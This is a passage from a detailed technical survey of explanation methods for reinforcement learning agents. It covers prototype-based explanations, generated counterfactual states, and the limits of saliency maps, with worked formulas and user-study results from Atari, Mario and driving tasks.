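To interpret a prototype, the researchers overlaid the 60 frames most similar to it and looked for what they shared. One Seaquest prototype, which stands for firing, shows the player's submarine just after it has shot a missile at an enemy coming in from the right. In the overlay, the submarine appears in several places near the bottom of the screen, but there are always enemies to its right. That is a plausible reason to fire, and it holds across frames that look somewhat different.

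A second prototype represents moving up. It shows a submarine that has rescued divers and has no enemies in front of it, which Ragodos and colleagues interpret as a case where it is safe to go up for oxygen. The overlay gives less support to this interpretation, because the frames mainly share the submarine's general position, while the amount of oxygen and the number of divers vary.

ProtoX may make some of its mistakes at flip points because it groups frames by the submarine's position and gives little weight to the few pixels that show whether the submarine has a diver. The researchers did not test this, but they could have erased the divers from the display and measured how much the similarity changed.

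### The agent that never jumped

The researchers did run a test of this kind. They trained a faulty Mario agent that never jumps, so the first Goomba, a small walking enemy, always kills it. They then trained ProtoX on recordings of the agent's play and used it to explain the moment when Mario runs into the Goomba. The most similar prototype was a frame from the start of the level, where the ground is clear and running is safe.

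To find out why the two frames counted as similar, they covered the prototype with a patch, one place at a time, and measured how much its similarity to the current frame changed. Only the sky seemed to matter, so they concluded that the agent behaves badly because it looks only at the blue sky. A version of ProtoX trained on a good agent matched the same frame to a different prototype, in which Mario jumps to hit a brick and kill a Goomba. This time the area around Mario mattered.

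The patches changed ProtoX's similarity score, not the agent's behaviour. ProtoX has no access to the agent's network and measures similarity with its own encoder. The faulty agent may use the sky, or it may ignore the image, since an agent that always runs right would also run into the Goomba.

The sky may also come from how the encoder is trained. If the faulty agent nearly always presses the same buttons, its recordings contain few near negatives, so the encoder gets little practice separating frames by action. It learns mainly from closeness in time and from rebuilding the image, where a large area of uniform blue counts for a lot. Because the action rarely changes, ProtoX can predict "run" correctly with almost any measure of similarity. High fidelity would not reveal the problem, because fidelity measures whether the actions match, not whether the reasons for them do.

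A more direct test would change the sky in the agent's input images and record what the agent does. If it kept running, the sky would still be only a feature of the explanation. Later methods avoid part of this difficulty by tying the prototypes to the agent's network. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* requires the agent to use the prototypes in its decisions, and *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) selects prototypes automatically from the agent's encoded states.

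### What the viewer has to supply

Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer needs to know how the game works to understand why a prototype calls for its action. Someone who had never played Seaquest would not know why a submarine with divers on board should go up. They also acknowledge that ProtoX may keep nearly identical prototypes, since merging removes only exact copies.

A prototype can also be hard to understand when the reason for an action appears only in later frames. The Seaquest agent had learned to expect enemies and fired before they came onto the screen, so some prototypes show a submarine shooting at nothing. These are faithful examples of what the agent does, but they do not show why it fired. A short clip that continued until the enemy arrived might have made them understandable, but ProtoX shows only what the agent had seen up to the shot.

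The researchers, who already knew the games and the method, chose and interpreted the examples themselves and did not run a user study. Their concern that unfamiliar pairs would lose people's trust is reasonable, but they did not measure whether viewers found ProtoX's pairs similar or whether seeing a pipe beside a hole helped anyone predict the agent's next jump.

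## Explaining an action by a look-alike state that gets a different one

ProtoX explains a jump by showing other frames in which Mario jumped. The opposite strategy is to show a frame that looks almost the same as the current one, but in which the agent would act differently. The small difference between the two frames should then be what decided the action. In the jumping game, the only visible difference between the jump frame and the frame one column earlier is that the agent was slightly farther from the obstacle in the earlier frame. Flip points provide such pairs naturally, but only when the agent changes its action.

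Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, generate the second frame instead, and call it a counterfactual state. If the agent takes action a in state s, the aim is to find the state s′ that

minimises d(s, s′), provided that π(s′) = a′,

where a′ is a different action and d is some distance between states.

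If d compares pixels and any image is allowed, the closest solution may be an adversarial example, in which changes too small for people to see alter the network's choice. Such an image explains nothing to a viewer, so the new frame must also look like one the game could produce. Olson and colleagues tried an existing method that works directly on pixels, but it returned either the original frame or one covered in "snow".

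### How the second frame is made

Olson and colleagues try to separate what affects the agent's choice from everything else in the frame. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers, E(s), and a generator rebuilds the frame from E(s) and the agent's action probabilities. They train a third network to predict those probabilities from E(s) alone, and train the encoder to make these predictions as uncertain as possible. E(s) should then contain only details that don't reveal the action, so the generator has to get the rest from the probabilities. The program creates a counterfactual state by keeping E(s) fixed and changing the probabilities.

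Simply setting the probability of a′ to 1 could produce an unrealistic frame, because the agent may never be that certain. The program therefore starts from the agent's last hidden layer and converts it into another list of numbers, z, in which small changes tend to correspond to realistic activity in the layer. It then looks for a nearby list, z\*, that minimises

‖z\* − z‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z\*)).

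The first term keeps z\* close to z in the agent's own representation rather than in pixels, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. Raising the probability of a′ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the second term by about 2.2, so the change is worthwhile only if it adds less than that to the squared distance. The generator then produces the frame from the new probabilities and the original E(s).

In one Seaquest result, an enemy appears on the left, and the agent would now turn the submarine around and fire. In another, the generator drew two submarines, which never happens in the game.

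Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL* that this training does not directly make the agent choose a′ when it sees the finished image. Their method groups recorded frames by the action the agent took, then learns to turn frames from one group into frames that look like those in another, as other programs turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras.

A generator, G, receives a frame and the desired action. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action from a frame. The generator learns to make frames that the discriminator accepts as real and matches to a′. To keep the rest of the picture unchanged, the training also penalises the difference between the original frame and one translated to a′ and back:

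‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁.

A generator that needlessly rearranged the pills in Pacman would have trouble putting them back.

Huber and colleagues then gave the generated frames to the agents and counted how often each agent chose the intended action.

| Agent | Olson's method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, rewarded for eating blue ghosts | 28% | 59% |
| Pacman, rewarded for eating power pills | 20% | 49% |
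| Pacman, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its own ship | 17% | 53% |

GANterfactual-RL did much better, but a caption such as "here the agent would go left" would still be false for 30% to 54% of its frames. One likely reason is that the generator learns from the discriminator's prediction of the action rather than from the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a frame from Olson's method that is supposed to make Ms Pacman move left but does not show her.

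A high success rate doesn't guarantee a good explanation either, since a program could reach 100% by returning one stock frame for each action. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) saw something similar in *SAFE-RL* when they tested Olson's method on two Ms Pacman agents. It changed the agents' action every time, but its images kept repeating the same scenes.

### What viewers learned

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people who were not experts in machine learning to rate Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93.

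In a second study, 60 people tried to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent could not see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the normal one. Participants watched both agents play and made a guess, then examined 20 pairs of frames and guessed again. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The other half saw real frames, chosen from 25 million recorded ones. Each was the closest match, in the agent's hidden layer, for which the agent took a different action.

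With generated frames, correct answers rose from 17 to 27 out of 30. None of these participants had identified the specific fault from the videos, but 60% did after seeing the frames. With real frames, correct answers fell from 19 to 14, although a drop of that size could be chance.

The real frames were realistic but often not close enough to the frame being explained. Some had extra aliens or came from a new round, so viewers could not tell which differences mattered. In the generated frames, the faulty agent's ship never moved, which made the fault easy to spot. The comparison somewhat favoured the generated frames, because Olson and colleagues had adjusted the training for the faulty agent to make the changes more visible.

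Huber and colleagues set a harder task, using the three Pacman agents in the table. Participants saw five frames from each agent's play and had to choose the objects that mattered most to that agent. A control group of 30 people saw only the original frames and averaged 0.80 out of 3. The 28 people who also saw counterfactuals from Olson's method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw those from GANterfactual-RL averaged 1.65.

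The GANterfactual-RL group's advantage over both other groups was statistically significant. However, the researchers excluded participants who had not looked at any counterfactuals, which they could not do in the control group. This may have left the two counterfactual groups with more attentive participants.

Understanding the agents better did not help people choose between them. The three groups did about equally well when asked which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing well also requires knowing which strategies work in Pacman. The counterfactuals did not make people more satisfied with the explanations, and some participants complained about visual flaws.

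### Close in looks but far apart in play

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, object that two states can have similar features but be many steps apart in play, or even impossible to get between. Their later paper, *ACTER* (2024), gives the example of a car that crashes into the vehicle ahead. One counterfactual state shows the car safely in the lane to its left, and another shows it safely in the lane to its right. Only the right lane was a real option because another vehicle was blocking the way into the left lane, but the two images alone don't show this.

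RACCER therefore searches for a sequence of actions, A, that leads from the present state, x, to a state in which the agent chooses a′. It scores each sequence on three measures, all of which should be low:

- Reachability, R, is the number of actions in the sequence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity, F, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself. (This is not the fidelity measured for ProtoX.)
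- Stochastic uncertainty, S, is the probability that the agent does not choose a′ at the end, because chance events have changed the situation along the way.

RACCER minimises a weighted sum, L = αR + βF + γS. Suppose all three weights are 1 and R is the number of actions divided by a maximum of 20. One sequence has two actions, which the agent would choose with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and it leads to a′ in nine simulations out of ten. Its score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8. Another has six actions, each with probability 0.9, and always leads to a′. Its score is 0.3 + 0.47 + 0 = 0.77, so RACCER selects it even though it is three times as long.

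Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on two small grid games. In one, the agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls can grow back and block its path.

| | Dragon game, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon game, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a counterfactual | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Agent chose the intended action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
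| Reachability (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Stochastic uncertainty (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

RACCER does better partly because it discards any state in which the agent doesn't choose a′ and directly minimises the last two measures. GANterfactual-RL received the worst score, 1, whenever a limited search could not find a path to the state it generated, so its scores near 1 show that paths were rarely found and don't measure how long they would have been. GANterfactual-RL was also designed for images rather than small grids. Most of RACCER's failures to find a counterfactual involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take in any state it could reach.

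In a user study, 63 people saw counterfactuals from RACCER and 58 saw ones from GANterfactual-RL before predicting the agent's actions in new states. The RACCER group was right 76.2% of the time and the other group 70.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. As in the Pacman study, the better explanations did not help people choose between agents. The RACCER group did not rate its explanations as significantly more actionable either, although making explanations actionable was a main reason for measuring reachability.

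*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) repeated the comparison on a simulated bike-sharing network. All of RACCER's states satisfied the network's basic rules, such as the limit on bikes at each station, compared with 82% of GANterfactual-RL's. RACCER took about 191 seconds per explanation, and a faster version took 35 seconds. GANterfactual-RL needed many hours of training, but then took less than a millisecond per explanation.

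Reachability matters more when someone wants advice on what to do than when they want to know what the agent responds to. Huber and colleagues describe a Pacman agent that avoids the shortest path to a pill. When they remove a ghost from the frame, the agent takes the short path, which suggests it was avoiding the ghost. Comparing the two frames is informative whether or not Pacman could have made the ghost disappear.

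Reachability also depends on direction, unlike an ordinary distance. In the jumping game, the agent can get from the frame before the jump to the jump frame in one step, but it can't run backwards to return. RACCER therefore could not show the earlier frame to explain the jump, although that frame would make the reason clear.

### What saliency maps leave out

A saliency map is a heat map over the frame. One method of making it blurs a small region at a time and measures how much the agent's output changes. Another calculates how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and a third covers whole objects. The map doesn't show what change would lead to a different action. In the jumping game, it might highlight the agent and the obstacle both in the jump frame and in the frame before it, although the two frames need opposite actions.

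People often draw stronger conclusions from saliency maps than the evidence supports. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on these maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of this kind, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the situation and not just the pixels.

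In Breakout, the map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. But when the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting changed, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

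In Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the highlighting stayed almost the same. The agent did depend on the score, but the maps gave little indication of how changing it would affect play.

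The third claim was that the Amidar agent pays more attention to nearby enemies. The maps had given this impression, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and how strongly the maps highlighted it. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on the highlighting.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by changing the situation. Their experiments covered one agent in each of two games, so they don't show that every map is misleading. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still use the maps mainly for exploration and tries to turn them into a more systematic measure.

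Samadi and colleagues combine the two approaches in SAFE-RL, which generates counterfactual frames but penalises changes outside the regions that a saliency map highlights. It also checks the frames against the agent during training. On a simulated motorway, its frames led the agent to choose the intended action at least 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% to 78% for GANterfactual-RL. In Ms Pacman, they did so only 39% to 43% of the time. The penalty could also be harmful if the saliency map misses the object that determines the action, because it would discourage the program from changing that object.

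### When one frame cannot show the reason

Many Atari agents receive the last four frames, but the methods of Olson and of Huber generate only one frame. Suppose a Pong agent moves its paddle up because the ball is rising. If the ball were at the same point but falling, the agent would move the paddle down. This counterfactual differs in the ball's direction of motion, which a single frame can't show.

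Huber and colleagues tested each generated frame on the agent by stacking four copies of it, which makes the ball appear to stand still. The agent's response therefore shows what it would do with a motionless ball, which may be very different from what it does when the ball is moving. The generator is also trained on misleading examples, because two frames can look the same but be paired with different actions when the frames before them differ.

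SAFE-RL generates all four frames, so it can change how objects move. This helps only if those frames contain the information that determines the action. With perceptual aliasing, as in the case of the robot arm that moves out and back, the closest image with a different action can be identical to the present one. The viewer would then see the same picture twice with different actions, so an explanation has to change the history instead.

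### Changing what happened earlier

RACCER-Rewind, a version of RACCER that Gajcin and colleagues also tested on the bike-sharing network, goes back several steps and looks for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now. In the two-button problem, where every image is identical, such an explanation could be that the agent is pressing blue because it last pressed red, and that it would otherwise press red.

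Other methods change past actions to explain an outcome rather than a decision. ACTER starts from a failure, such as a crash, and looks for a similar sequence of actions that would have prevented it. It favours sequences that make few, recent changes and still work when chance events turn out differently. Gajcin and Dusparic tested it on 247 crashes in a simulated motorway game, allowing it to change the last five actions. It found a way to avoid 89% of the crashes, changing 1.5 actions on average. The best of five simpler methods, which could change only one action, avoided 53%. ACTER also found a way to save the plant in all 62 failures of a farming game, but these solutions scored 0 for reliability under other weather conditions.

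Recent work defines the problem in terms of reward. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the smallest change in a series of actions, such as insulin doses, that would have earned more reward. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) finds the fewest changes that guarantee a chosen expected reward, even in the worst case that fits what is known about the environment.

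A viewer may instead want to know why the agent did not do something else. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) compares what would happen after the agent's chosen action with what would happen after an alternative. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets users describe the alternative in ordinary language, such as more conservative behaviour. These comparisons can justify a choice only if the agent chose well. In *Know your Trajectory* (2025), every alternative to one selected run of a simulated swinging arm took longer to reach the goal, but several alternatives were faster when the run was selected using an older measure of importance.

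Replaying the past is easy in a simulator, where ACTER can repeat a crash with all the other vehicles behaving exactly as before. It is harder with a recording from the real world, where hidden factors also affected what happened. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot, on its own, work out what another action would have led to under the same hidden conditions. Its remedy is to take the observed outcome and add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions:

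outcome under a′ ≈ observed outcome + prediction for a′ − prediction for a.

Suppose a model predicts that a boat will move 5 metres at low power and 8 metres at high power, but at low power the boat moves only 3 metres because of a current. At high power it would have moved about 3 + (8 − 5) = 6 metres, not 8. On four simulators, predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it. The correction works best over short time steps and when the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces. It can fail when outcomes change abruptly, as in a collision, so it may not help with the crashes that ACTER explains in simulation.

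## Whether viewers see the likeness that the agent uses

An example explains an action only if the viewer can see what it shares with the current frame and the agent acted because of that likeness. When ProtoX shows Mario at a hole to explain why he jumps at a pipe, a viewer may conclude that he jumps at obstacles. But ProtoX might have matched the two frames by their blue sky, and the viewer couldn't tell from the pictures.

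Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is when viewers don't see the likeness that an agent uses. Studies of image classifiers suggest that people often fail to see the similarity that a network uses. Other researchers have let people choose the examples, or have built agents that act by comparing states with examples. Some report that the examples help people predict when an agent will fail.

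### Evidence from image classifiers

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, studied ProtoPNet, a network that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs. If d is the L2 distance between the representations of a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

log((d + 1) / (d + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is about 0.69 at a distance of 1. To reach 4, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe as very high, the distance has to fall to about 0.02.

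They argue that people can interpret such a network only if it treats two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. The network can fail this condition by treating patches as similar when they look different to a person, or as different when they look similar, so they tested for both.

In the first experiment, the researchers looked for patches that the network treats as similar but a person does not. They started with photographs that the network had classified correctly by matching, for example, a stored patch of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. They then searched for small pixel changes that would raise the similarity at the stomach and lower it at the head. No pixel could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. After the changes, the network still named the right species, but it matched the stored head to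 the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head.

The second experiment tested whether the network can score two images differently when they look almost the same to a person. The researchers compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. They then gave the network a compressed test photograph from one of these species, followed by the original. The similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply for the original. Accuracy also fell, which suggests that the network had learned to use the compression marks as a sign of the species. The explanation still pointed to a part of the bird.

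The JPEG result is more worrying in practice because the misleading pattern can arise without anyone designing it, whenever training images come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly present individual examples, so their work does not show how often such mismatches occur. They say that ProtoPNet's explanations usually make sense, and they recommend caution rather than abandoning prototypes. Training on altered images made the network more robust but less accurate.

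In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use these explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each and hid the species names so participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four predictions for the same photograph and picked the correct one. The table compares two prototype methods with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map over the photograph.

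| | Grad-CAM | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 72.4% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct choices out of four (25% by chance) | 71.2% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. The last row covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly. On photographs it had misclassified, the share of correct choices with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, about the level of chance. The researchers did not test the two prototype methods on misclassified photographs in this task.

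ProtoTree's result bears most directly on similarity. This network arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each branch whether the prototype is present in the photograph. Participants made the last two decisions themselves, which led to one of four species, and succeeded 33.8% of the time. If their two judgements agreed with the network's independently and equally often, each agreed about 58% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34), compared with 50% for coin flips. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so confusion about trees can't explain much of the low agreement.

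Participants' similarity ratings were also almost uncorrelated with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). The evidence for ProtoPNet is less clear. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, and their wording implies that a negative value would indicate agreement. They infer a gap between the ratings and the model's scores because neither correlation was statistically significant. But a correlation of −0.52 with a p-value of 0.12 could also come from moderate agreement measured on too few data points.

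*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design of these studies because people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and because the studies hid the similarity values that the networks use to make predictions. This objection is a good reason to distrust the correlations, and ProtoPNet might have done better if participants had seen its scores. The objection applies less to the ProtoTree task, in which participants only had to decide whether a prototype was present.

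Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 once they had seen how well they did. A viewer's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation works.

### What carries over to agents

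Hoffmann and colleagues' condition is too strict for an agent. In the jumping game, the jump frame and the frame before it look alike to a person, but an agent that plays well has to treat them differently. We should therefore expect some frames to look similar to a person but not to the network. In such cases, the viewer needs to notice the small difference that changes which action is right.

The opposite mismatch, where viewers see a likeness that the model didn't use, is as much of a problem for agents as for bird classifiers. The timer in Sonic the Hedgehog could play the same role as the compression marks. If an agent matched two frames by the timer, a viewer comparing them might think it had matched them by the character's position.

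Agents may be even harder to explain in this way than image classifiers. ProtoPNet marks the part of the bird that it compared, while ProtoX shows whole frames. A viewer who sees Mario, a pipe, a cloud and a score in each frame has to guess which of them mattered in the comparison.

People's readiness to believe an explanation probably extends to agents too, since nothing about it depends on birds. But correct predictions are harder to interpret in studies of agents. Few people can identify 200 species of bird, whereas many know how to drive and can predict what a driving agent will do by asking what they would do themselves. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that they learned anything from the examples.

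### Letting people choose the examples

One reply is that people should choose the prototypes, because they can pick situations that other people will recognise. Kenny, Tucker and Shah did this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, which introduced the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net). PW-Net builds on an agent that has already learned to act. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the notes that accompany the code, *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, lists turning left, turning right, accelerating and braking as the concepts that the researchers chose for a driving game.

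In 2023, Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out how PW-Net works. The original agent consists of an encoder, which turns a state s into a list of numbers z, and a last layer, which turns z into an action. PW-Net keeps the encoder and replaces the last layer with three steps:

1. For each prototype, a small projection network converts z into a new list of numbers.
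2. PW-Net compares this list with the prototype's. If D is the squared distance between them, the similarity is log((D + 1) / (D + ε)), almost the same formula as ProtoPNet's.
3. For each action, PW-Net multiplies the similarities by weights and adds up the results.

People set the weights as well as the prototypes. Only the projections learn, and they learn to reproduce the original agent's actions.

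Suppose a negative output means steering left, and the weights are −1 for the left-turn example and +1 for the right-turn example. If the squared distances are 0.05 and 4, and ε is 0.0001, the similarities are about 3.04 and 0.22. The output is −3.04 + 0.22 = −2.82, so the car turns left.

Unlike ProtoX, PW-Net uses the agent's own encoder. The wrapped agent acts on the similarities that the viewer sees, so if the sky affects a similarity score, it also affects the driving.

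However, people choose only the pictures, and training determines what counts as similar to them. If braking has one example, its output is the similarity to that example times a constant weight, so the similarity shows only how strongly the car is braking, which the viewer could already see from the action. Training requires only that the projection give high scores in states where the original agent braked. These states may all show a sharp bend, like the example, but the method doesn't ensure this.

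Kenny and colleagues found in a user study that PW-Net supported better trust calibration and task performance than either standard explanations or an unexplained agent. Trust is well calibrated if people trust an agent when it will succeed and distrust it when it will fail. Vamshi and Yang add that the human-chosen examples helped participants predict both successes and failures. These results are good evidence that the examples are useful, though people can learn when an agent fails without learning which features it uses to match states.

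### Finding the examples automatically

Asking people to choose representative states doesn't work for every task. Vamshi and Yang give the example of Humanoid Standup, in which a simulated body has to stand up. The agent receives a long list of measurements instead of an image and controls 17 joints and rotors, so it is hard for a person to say which state best represents each action.

Borzillo and colleagues' method, Shared-PW-Net, learns the prototypes, starting from clusters of the states in which the original agent took each action. It gives every action a few slots. Each slot begins as a weighted mixture of all the prototypes, and training gradually narrows it to one. A penalty makes two slots of the same action less likely to end up with the same prototype, but different actions can share one. Like ProtoX, the method regularly replaces each prototype with the closest recorded state.

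Shared-PW-Net can therefore show several situations behind one action. In one driving version with six prototypes and three slots per action, steering used two examples of right turns and one of a left turn. Both right-turn examples also counted towards braking, which makes sense because cars brake before bends. But viewers can't tell from the picture which aspect mattered for which action. The direction of the bend should matter for steering, and its closeness for braking.

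The wrapped agents scored about as well as the originals, with 219.4 against 218.4 in the driving game and 13.0 against 11.9 in Pong. But in Pong, Shared-PW-Net picked the original agent's action only 88.1% of the time, and PW-Net 88.9%. If someone kept using the original agent, then in about one frame in nine the explanation would describe an action the agent did not choose. Borzillo and colleagues relied on their own interpretation of the prototypes and did not run a user study.

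The method that Vamshi and Yang published in March 2026 chooses the prototypes before it trains PW-Net. A small network, h, turns each encoded state into 50 numbers. For every action, training also learns a point called a proxy, which should end up close to the states in which the agent took that action. If d is the distance from a state to the proxy, the loss for the proxy is

log(1 + Σ₊ exp(α(d − ε))) + log(1 + Σ₋ exp(−α(d − ε))).

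The first sum runs over states with the proxy's action and the second over all other states. The constant α sets how sharply the loss changes with distance, and ε here is a margin. The paper prints the two signs reversed, presumably a misprint, since that would push each proxy away from its own states. With α = 10 and ε = 0.1, a single state with the proxy's action contributes about 4.0 to the loss at a distance of 0.5 and 0.7 at a distance of 0.1, so training pulls the state closer to the proxy.

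Another loss preserves the shape of the data by approximating the states with small flat regions of three dimensions each and keeping states in the same region close together. After training, the recorded state nearest to each proxy becomes the prototype for that proxy's action.

The proxies need separate actions, but a car can brake and steer at once. Vamshi and Yang therefore label each state by its strongest control, so braking hard while steering slightly counts only as braking. The table shows the average rewards.

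| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Automatic prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 |
| Acrobot | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |

The automatic method did about as well as the original agent, or better, on every task. People had chosen PW-Net's prototypes only for Car Racing and Pong. For the other tasks, PW-Net used simple substitutes, such as the average of the states for each action.

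Reward is a poor measure of how well the examples explain the agent. In Car Racing, agents with human-chosen and automatic prototypes earned almost the same reward, regardless of how viewers judged the prototypes. The choice of prototypes can still greatly affect performance, since using cluster centres reduced the reward to −1.6. In Pong, the agent with automatic prototypes scored about three points more than the agent it was meant to explain, so the two cannot always have chosen the same actions.

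The main method also keeps only one prototype per action. If we used it to explain Mario's jumps, it could show a pipe or a hole but not both, and the viewer would miss one of the two reasons to jump. When Vamshi and Yang tried more prototypes, rewards rose and then levelled off in Bipedal Walker, but rose and then fell in Pong. They suggest that encoding pixels introduces noise, which builds up as prototypes are added.

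### Predicting when a car will fail

Vamshi and Yang used the Car Racing agent to test their examples on people. One group of 25 looked at the automatically chosen prototypes, which served as a general guide to how the agent behaves. Another group of 25 saw no prototypes and read only that the car had learned to drive fast from millions of simulations. Both groups looked at 20 driving scenes and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

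Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, and the car handled them all safely. The two groups gave these scenes similar ratings. The other ten scenes came from a modified game with new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in them. The group with prototypes rated these scenes more accurately, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety.

This result is useful because anticipating failures is a main reason for wanting explanations. But it doesn't show that participants saw the likeness the agent uses. Every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so someone who distrusted anything new would have done very well. The prototypes show ordinary driving, which makes it easy to notice that a red obstacle is out of place. The text the other group read may also have made them more confident in the car. A stricter test would add unfamiliar scenes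 the car handles and familiar ones in which it fails.

Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well each prototype represented its action. Human-chosen and automatic prototypes scored about equally for accelerating, and people slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. These ratings measure whether a picture looks to a person like a typical case of an action, such as braking. A picture can score well even if the network matches it to other frames for reasons no one can see.

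### Building the examples into the agent

PW-Net and its successors imitate an agent that has already learned its task. *This State Looks Like That* (ICML 2026) introduces ProtoSAC, an agent that uses prototypes from the start. ProtoSAC modifies SAC, the learning algorithm that DBC also builds on. Each prototype represents a cluster of states and has its own bell-shaped distribution of actions. In a new state, ProtoSAC mixes these distributions, giving more weight to prototypes more similar to that state.

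Suppose there are two prototypes with average steering values of 0.5 and −0.5, and their weights in the current state are 0.9 and 0.1. The average action is then 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. On eight control tasks, ProtoSAC performed as well as ordinary SAC.

Like PW-Net, ProtoSAC chooses its action using the same similarity that it shows in its explanation. Unlike PW-Net, it doesn't imitate another agent, so its explanation can't misrepresent another agent's choices.

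Even when an agent uses the same similarity that it displays, a person may not be able to see it. ProtoPNet classifies birds by the similarities it displays, yet Hoffmann and colleagues got it to match a head to a stomach. Its explanation accurately showed the match, but a viewer could not have understood it.

A still picture can also leave out information that the right action depends on, such as the ball's motion in Pong. One of ProtoSAC's tasks is landing a lunar module, where the right thrust depends on how fast the module is falling. A viewer would need a video clip or the module's speed to see why the agent matched a state to a prototype.

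Another option is to put the likeness into words. Kenny has since worked on the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which explains a self-driving car's decisions with phrases such as "close to cyclist". In September 2026, MIT News reported that these explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately on a private track. Larger online studies with real scenes from Las Vegas gave similar results, according to MIT AeroAstro. A phrase saves the viewer from guessing what two pictures have in common, but the system can use only the concepts its designers included.

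### The missing test on look-alike states

None of these prototype studies reports what people predict the agent will do in states that look alike but in which it acts differently. Participants in the bird studies answered questions about species, and those in Vamshi and Yang's study answered questions about safety. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found that only 55 of the 238 papers it covered included a user study.

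User studies of counterfactual states have shown that asking people to predict an agent's actions is feasible. *ReShap* (2026), which explains agents without prototypes, also includes such a test. Participants see selected states from Atari games and a readable version of the policy, then predict the agent's action.

A similar test for prototypes could use flip points, where the agent changes its action. Participants would see the frames just before and just after the change, each with its most similar prototypes, and predict the agent's action in both. A control group would see only the frames, because people who know the game might predict the actions correctly without prototypes.

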